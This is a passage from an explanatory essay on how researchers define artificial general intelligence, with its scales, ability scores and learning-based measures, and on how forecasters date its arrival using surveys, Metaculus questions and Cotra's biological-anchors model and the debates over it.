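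When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added a financial criterion for AGI, reportedly $100 billion in profits. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that the term then no longer describes what a system can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues make the same objection in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

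After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, according to Huxiu, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the terms that depended on such a declaration with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI.

The companies may have had purely commercial reasons for the change, so it doesn't prove that the definition failed. Still, anyone can check a date, while checking "AGI" required a panel of experts, who would have had to settle questions that the charter leaves open. Aguilera Briones argues that a public standard for AGI therefore needs clear wording, and that people also have to know who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules.

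### Ranking machines against people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate breadth separately, as narrow or general, so Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso system and AlphaFold a narrow superhuman one. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

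To earn a general rating, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. It doesn't need to have a body or think as people do. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is measured against that of fluent, literate people.

Existing definitions of AGI fall far apart on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many subjects, a standard that corresponds to the emerging level. The definition that Legg and Goertzel popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits the competent level. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to the virtuoso level.

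Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or how many of them a system must master, which weakens their definition. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. A system that is competent at 80 out of 100 tasks would pass if "most" means more than half, but fail if it means 90%. If the testers then added 20 tasks that it can't do, its share would fall to 67%, though the system hadn't changed. Morris and colleagues knew this and wanted a test that would keep gaining tasks, but they did not build one.

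In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to classifying systems as only narrow or general, and propose several levels of breadth. The added levels are an improvement because a program that can do half of what people do differs from both a chess program and a person.

Goldfeder and colleagues also apply their argument about finite resources to this definition and call it infeasible. That seems too strong, because Morris and colleagues require AGI to do only most of what people can do, and humanity already does all of it with finite brains and a finite supply of food.

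### Copying the make-up of the mind

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that equals or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities that covers, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. If people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember stories well, both tasks probably draw on a shared ability. Psychologists looked for such patterns across many tests and arrived at a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

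One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. From the rest they derive ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. These are the scores, in percentage points, that they gave two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
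|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 7 of the 10 points for reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2 points), working out what other people believe (2) and planning (1). It got 2 of the 4 points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. It got nothing for adaptation (1 point), which is usually tested with a card game in which players must infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". For memory retrieval, GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for fluency but none of the 4 for accuracy, because it often made things up. One sample question tests for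 this by asking about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

The 57% total describes the AI of 2025, since OpenAI has now released GPT-6. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still relies on Hendrycks and colleagues' scores.

#### Adding up abilities

GPT-5's total score of 57% includes a zero for storing long-term memories, which means it could not reliably recall a film that a user had shown it the previous weekend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone would call such a system generally intelligent, however many points it collected for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together,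 would reduce GPT-5's result to zero. The choice between the two depends on whether we think each ability adds to general intelligence separately or general intelligence requires all of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe equal weighting as one of many possible choices, and they recommend publishing all ten scores because a system that scores 90% overall could still have no long-term memory, a kind of amnesia.

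A deeper problem is that the theory comes from differences between people. An ability that every healthy adult has will barely show up in such data, because everyone scores about the same. No intelligence test for adults checks whether the candidate knows that a cup falls when someone lets go of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that human tests can mislead when applied to machines, because their designers wanted to tell people apart, not to test for abilities that all people share. McCarthy's example of repeating digits is the reverse case, since it reveals something about a child but nothing about a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues partly fill the gap by adding very easy questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

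Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also moves somewhat from human-level towards human-like AI. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they are suspicious of workarounds. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a huge amount of text at the start of every session. The researchers call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on work that takes weeks. If they are right, a performance test would reveal the failure anyway. If a workaround performed perfectly, it's hard to see why the system should lose points for it, unless the aim is to build something that resembles a person.

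#### Adding human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, and that many graduates would fall short of it. They did not publish scores for people on the same tasks.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the AI systems, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample would reflect the population, except that everyone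 in it would have finished secondary school. Testers would keep the tasks secret so that no model could train on them, and an outside party would check the results.

The outcome would be a profile showing what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score, which avoids the argument about how to weight the faculties. Burnell and colleagues test whole systems, including any built-in tools, and disregard how they work, so they would accept a system that succeeds by a method unlike a human's. They recognize that this makes some results harder to interpret, since a system that looks up a historical date online has demonstrated search rather than memory.

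This is only a plan so far, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues present describe imaginary systems. They found few good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. According to Huxiu, DeepMind has offered $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of the faculties with the largest gaps.

### Learning as people learn

Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that the score on any test of what a system can do now may reflect what the system has already seen rather than its ability. We wouldn't consider an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject she had never studied. A machine may likewise fail because it never saw the material, or pass because it has already seen the answers.

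In 2019, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the tasks differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems that started with the same knowledge both solve 80% of a new set of puzzles, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after ten million. A performance test would rank them equally, but by Chollet's measure the system that needed ten is far more intelligent.

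Nobody can remove what a person is born knowing, so a fair comparison with humans has to give the machine the same starting knowledge. Chollet based this knowledge on research suggesting that babies have a basic grasp of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. His puzzles, called ARC, use no words and require only this kind of knowledge. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

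Chollet's measure is hard to apply outside such puzzles, because calculating it requires knowing everything that a system had built in and everything it had practised, and most AI companies keep their training data secret. It also requires a way to compare a million words of text with a rule that a programmer wrote in. The puzzles themselves are an imperfect test, because a company can train its model on thousands of similar ones. A system could also learn efficiently but only within a narrow range of tasks. Murray Shanahan's 2015 definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, covers both learning and breadth by requiring a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

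Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. The table sorts the main definitions in this way and shows which people each one uses as a standard.

| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? | Which people? |
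|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Do, ideally after learning | Important things people do: paid jobs | Workers in each job |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Important things people do: most valuable work | "Humans" |
| Morris and colleagues | Do, including learning new skills | Most mental tasks people can do | Adults who have the skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Mental tasks people can do, in ten groups | A well-educated adult |
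| Burnell and colleagues | Do, with learning as one faculty | Mental tasks people can do, in ten groups | Adults who finished secondary school |
| Chollet's measure | Learn | New tasks that need only basic human knowledge | People, for their starting knowledge |
| Universal intelligence | Do | Anything computable | None |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learn | Anything important, including what people can't do | Whoever is best at each task |

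Doing and learning overlap more than they appear to in the table, because a test of performance can include tasks that nobody could do without learning something first.

### Which human?

The phrase "human-level" leaves open whether a machine has to match an average adult, an expert, the best person in the world or all of humanity together. The choice can determine whether a translation program counts as human-level. An average adult speaks one or two languages, a professional interpreter perhaps four, and the most gifted learners a few dozen, while humanity as a whole speaks about 7,000. A program that translates well between 200 languages covers more than any individual ever has, but only a small fraction of the languages humanity speaks.

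Researchers have defined AGI at points all along this range. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates a weak form of AGI, at the level of an average person, from a full form that does roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and has defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what one educated person can do, and deliberately exclude the combined knowledge of all such people.

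Researchers at the same company can compare AI with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues (2023) compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues (2026) compare it with a cross-section of adults. Suppose 5% of adults can program, and a system programs better than only the weakest tenth of those programmers. The 2023 method puts the system at the 10th percentile. The 2026 method puts it at about the 95th, because it also counts the 95% of adults who can't program.

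Combining abilities raises the bar further, because a person who is average overall is usually below average at something. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but very few individuals could do the same. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the proportion of people above the median on every one would be:

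(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

In reality the faculties are correlated. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would rise to one in 11, but only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Morris and colleagues have far more skills in mind, and nobody is at once a median surgeon, a median tax lawyer and a median speaker of Finnish. So even a machine that is only "competent" at most things people do would have a wider range than any human has ever had.

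The human standard also depends on which tools people may use. Morris and colleagues point out that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a person driving a modern car with safety aids. If people may also use AI, the standard rises with each new model, and a machine could improve every year without reaching it.

### Is "human-level" a property at all?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that human-level intelligence is "not a definitional criterion but a sociological comparison". People differ in culture, schooling and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results and no agreed limit on time or money. Majumdar's remedy is to attach all of these to every claim. A system *A* then has no level of generality in itself, only an average score:

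*G*(*A*) = the average of Π(τ, *A*; *B*) over tasks τ drawn from a mix μ

Here Π is how well the system does on a task, *B* is the time, memory and other resources it is allowed to use, and μ specifies how often each kind of task comes up.

Whether a machine outscores a person can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a machine scores 1 on arithmetic and 0.2 on calming an angry customer, while a person scores 0.6 on both. There is no fact about which is more capable overall until someone chooses the mix. The machine averages 0.92 and beats the person if 90% of the tasks are arithmetic, but it averages 0.28 and loses if only 10% are.

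Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. With a pass mark of 0.6, the machine in the example passes if half the tasks are arithmetic and fails if 49.9% are. This is less troubling than it sounds, because every test with a pass mark has the same feature, including the driving tests we rely on to decide who can drive.

Comparing AI with humans can be useful. In the 1780s James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who used horses, so he set the power of one horse at 33,000 foot-pounds per minute. Horses vary a lot, and few could keep up that rate all day, but the unit worked because its value was fixed. "Human-level" works equally well for a single task. A hospital can test whether a program reads X-rays as accurately as its own radiologists and get a clear result. The analogy with horsepower fails when tasks are combined, because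 human ability, unlike power, is not a single quantity.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that it lets researchers treat choices about values as if they were technical. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to drop AGI, but they accept a single guiding goal and think the human standard makes it too modest.

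Specific goals are better for deciding what to build next. For example, a lab that sets out to reduce errors in medical advice will know whether it has succeeded. But researchers still need a word for broad ability, because one system that can do most human work would raise questions about employment and safety that many separate tools might not.

Researchers defend the human standard on the grounds that people are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". LeCun would dispute that human intelligence is general, but nobody has a better example. Definitions that leave people out have not produced a usable test. The 2007 book that helped to spread the term AGI described systems that could solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones, according to Burnell and colleagues, but that description doesn't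 specify how much variety is enough. Universal intelligence is defined exactly, but no computer can calculate it. Researchers can carry out a comparison with people, although it is crude, and most readers have some idea of what the result means.

A scale of human percentiles can't show which of two systems is stronger once both beat every human. Morris and colleagues, for example, put the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero in the same superhuman category. The scale also can't measure abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser pulses, which some machines already have. Human scores are most informative while machines are within the human range, and a system can exceed that range in one ability long before it reaches it in another.

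## How do forecasters use the human brain?

A forecast also needs to define the event it predicts. Most forecasters define it by comparing machines with human workers. Some also estimate how much computing a brain does, use that as a measure of how much human-level AI will require, and predict when engineers will be able to afford it. The two comparisons can be wrong independently, since predicting when machines will outperform workers doesn't require knowing anything about neurons.

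### Every task or every job?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been asking AI researchers almost the same questions since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

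*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 20,000 were contacted, and 2,778 replied. The combined forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A different random group of respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", the point when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

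These milestones are almost the same. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do the surgeon's job too. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar gap. Its 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away and HLMI about 45 years away.

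Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting the automation of jobs, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Picturing a surgeon at work may make the difficulties more vivid than reading the phrase "every task". Respondents may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. On any of these explanations, the gap comes from how respondents interpreted the questions, not from how fast machines are improving.

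The dates also depend on the statistical methods used to combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them a date such as 2116 comes from extending the curve far beyond the last year in the question. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

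The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier since the group's previous survey, only a year before. Respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, as the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reported in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but had not published the results when the *FAQ* on its methods appeared in October 2025.

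### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and build up a public record of accuracy. It avoids the vagueness of "every task" by listing specific tests. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, posted a question in January 2020 about the first "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
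- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms of its first level in less than 100 hours of play.

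Each test uses people as the standard in a different way. In the Turing test, they are the judges and rivals, and in the exam, they are the other candidates. The 90% expected on the sentences is based on roughly what people score. The 100-hour limit keeps practice within what a keen human player might manage, so the test measures data efficiency as well as skill.

The stronger question, about the first "general" AI, has harder tests. According to a copy of the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, each must be a task that at least some people can complete. The Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try hard to identify the machine, and the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. It must average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57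 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

Like most definitions of AGI, this one requires more than any single person can do. Ordinary members of the public who took the 57-subject exam scored about 35% on average.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. For general AI, the middle half of the forecasters' combined probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median has moved in both directions. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it was April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 by October that year.

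Both questions are about when someone will build, test and announce such a system, which could be some time after a system could have passed the tests. A laboratory has little commercial reason to have its latest model play Montezuma's Revenge or build a toy Ferrari, and the Loebner Prize no longer takes place.

### How a definition moves the date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests). In April and May 2026 it used a much stricter definition of AGI. To qualify, a system on the market had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

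The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Metaculus forecasters expect "general AI" two decades earlier, although their definition includes physical work and the paper's does not.

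Most of that difference could come from the word "every". Suppose AI becomes good enough to do 50 of 100 desk jobs in 2030 and all 100 in 2050. Two forecasters who both foresee this will still give dates 20 years apart if one takes AGI to mean half of the jobs and the other takes it to mean all of them.

The abbreviation HLMI has had several meanings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made forecasts for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for this kind of AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict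 2025 AI progress?*, most of those people were early in their AI careers, and many shared the outlook of the AI safety community.

| Forecast | What machines must do | Who answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests | Users of the site, 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four harder tests, one physical | Users of the site, 2026 | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, HLMI | Beat people at every cognitive task | Volunteers who forecast 2025 | 2030 |
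| AI Impacts, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beat top professionals in every desk job | Invited experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Do every job better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The forecasts in the table come from different people answering different questions, so the table can't show how many years each change in wording adds. It does show that a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is incomplete without the definition the experts were given.

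### Dates from the speed of a brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated when computers would be as fast as the human brain. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose processing scientists understand best. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match it, and multiplied by 10,000 to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. From the trend in computer speeds, he expected supercomputers to be that fast by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030.

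The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, but neither it nor any supercomputer of the next decade could hold a conversation.

In 2001 Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ per second

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2023. In that year, a $1,600 graphics card could do a few times 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second, so he was too optimistic by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. He allowed extra time for the software and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

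Both men estimated the computing needed to run a mind. A machine also has to acquire its abilities through training, which takes far more computing than using the trained network for a few seconds. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore tried to estimate the computing needed for training.

### The six biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI by its effects on the economy. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She used the brain only to estimate how much computing such AI would need.

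She first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such an AI with the techniques of 2020. She then assumes that this number falls each year as researchers find better algorithms, while computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely at about the time someone can afford the training.

The number of FLOP is the hardest part to estimate, and Cotra used six quantities from biology, her "anchors". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains them as follows:

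- **Lifetime.** Training takes as much computing as a human brain does between birth and the age of 32.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. This is by far the highest of the six figures.
- **Three neural network anchors.** Training produces a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Trends from machine learning then give the number of examples that a network of that size needs. The three versions assume short, medium and long "horizons", meaning how much experience it takes to find out whether a change has made the system better or worse.
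- **Genome.** The trained system has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but still does as much computing per second as a brain. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, this version assumes that training works somewhat like evolution.

The horizon makes an enormous difference. A network that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while someone who runs a company may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. Suppose a network needs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times the 10¹⁵ that Cotra took from Carlsmith's work as the speed of a brain, and has to learn from 2.2 × 10¹³ examples. The total is:

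- 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each example takes one second
- 8 × 10³² FLOP if each takes an hour
- 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP if each takes a year

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, with the largest share going to the medium horizon. She also reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Scott Alexander summarises the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

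### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does, by the age of 32:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, a third of that lifetime's compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 lifetimes' worth. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it could not have taken over the job of an average 32-year-old office worker, let alone made the economy grow ten times faster.

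This refutes the claim that a lifetime's worth of computing is enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2023. It does not show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the wrong estimate of the brain's speed, because GPT-4 and a brain use their computing for different things. If the true speed were 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10²⁶ FLOP, more than GPT-4's training used. If every neuron needed the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, a lifetime would take about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

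The lifetime anchor's failure in 2023 doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP can never be enough. If the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right, people learn with about that much computation, although they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The failure hardly affected Cotra's forecast, because she gave the anchor very little weight.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, he argues, and they can infer almost nothing from the computing used by the brain, which evolution designed, about how much a different design would need.

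Yudkowsky compares computing with energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they use computing just as differently, and that forecasts based on the brain's computing power seem reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute.

He also thought the estimate was likely to be too late, as forecasts tend to be when they assume today's method with steady improvements. Researchers' knowledge grows, so the method that looks most efficient today will probably look wasteful in 30 years. He pointed out that Cotra's median also fitted Platt's law, an old joke that people always predict AI in about 30 years.

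The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that law very well. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the expected wait fell by 21 years in only seven years.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. Her report does not predict that someone will build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. Karnofsky valued the report more for setting bounds on the date than for predicting a particular year. If a known method would work by a certain date, even inefficiently, transformative AI will probably arrive by then, and a better method would only bring it sooner.

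This is a good defence of an upper limit, but it strengthens Yudkowsky's point about direction. If better ideas can only make human-level AI arrive sooner, the date when the wasteful method becomes affordable should be late in the range of possible dates, not in the middle. Cotra allowed for better ideas by making the requirement fall each year, so the dispute is about whether she made it fall fast enough.

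The comparison with energy is weaker. Since about 2010, AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers used more computing to train them, and nobody has found a similar law for watts that holds regardless of how efficient the chips are. Computing is therefore a sensible quantity to track. This regularity shows how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show how much computing human-level AI would need. Cotra still relied on the brain to estimate that, and nobody has fully answered Yudkowsky's doubts about doing so.

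### What happened to the 2052 date?

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. Her main reason, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything remote workers can do, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought an AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, and automation made research ten times faster, it would take one year. Because the same forecaster used both definitions, the effect of the definition on the date is clearer here than in a comparison between surveys.

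In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that smaller models trained on more text would do better for the same money. Cotra took this as a reason to expect AI later, since a network as large as a brain would now need more examples than she had assumed. Some readers objected that a discovery that makes training cheaper can hardly delay AI. The discovery implies a delay only if the network must be as large as a brain, and it also gave a reason to doubt that. Brains can't easily get more data, because an animal would have to live longer, so evolution may have made them larger than a machine with plenty of text needs to be.

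In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. It gave a median of 2043. Two years later John Crox compared both models with data since 2020. Alexander describes the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Cotra and Davidson were close to right about spending and the price of chips. Their large mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year, when the real figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective computing, which adjusts for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

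Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a broad ability. Alexander cites later research that instead found faster progress on harder tasks.

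In 2020 the most advanced model was about 12 powers of ten short of a typical requirement in Cotra's report. In a simplified calculation, closing that gap takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives a date of 2042. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 11.7 years, which moves the date to 2032. Crox's full calculation, with Davidson's model and the corrected figures, gives 2030.

By the same arithmetic, the choice of anchor affects the forecast date less than it might seem to. If a brain-based requirement is a thousand times too high, the date will be five and a half years too late at the slower growth rate and three years too late at the faster one. But the neural network anchors alone differ by more than a factor of ten million, so the choice among them can move the date by seven years or more even at the faster rate.

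### Who was right?

Alexander thinks the report was nearly right. It correctly predicted that progress would come from building ever larger data centres, and correcting one number would have given almost the date many forecasters now favour. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but says the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a new approach did appear. GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much computing power for training as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason at length before they answer. One reader replied that this was a one-time gain, worth about two years of progress, and that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people.

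The essay mainly criticizes Cotra's method. Rough estimates work when every step is roughly right. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of nearly five. But one wild guess ruins the result, and averaging it with other guesses may not help. More than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The essay answers that if an economist's forecast included two absurd scenarios that happened to cancel, we would have a reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

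That is a fair criticism of the evolution anchor as an estimate of what engineers will need. It matters less if the anchor is only a very high upper limit, which is how Karnofsky read such figures.

The dispute also concerned money, because Open Philanthropy used such forecasts to decide what to fund. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of promoting bad timelines over saner ones. One participant in the discussion answered that it wasn't obvious that Cotra's dates had turned out worse than Yudkowsky's. The two records are hard to compare because Yudkowsky has given few dates, apart from a not entirely serious even bet on 2030.

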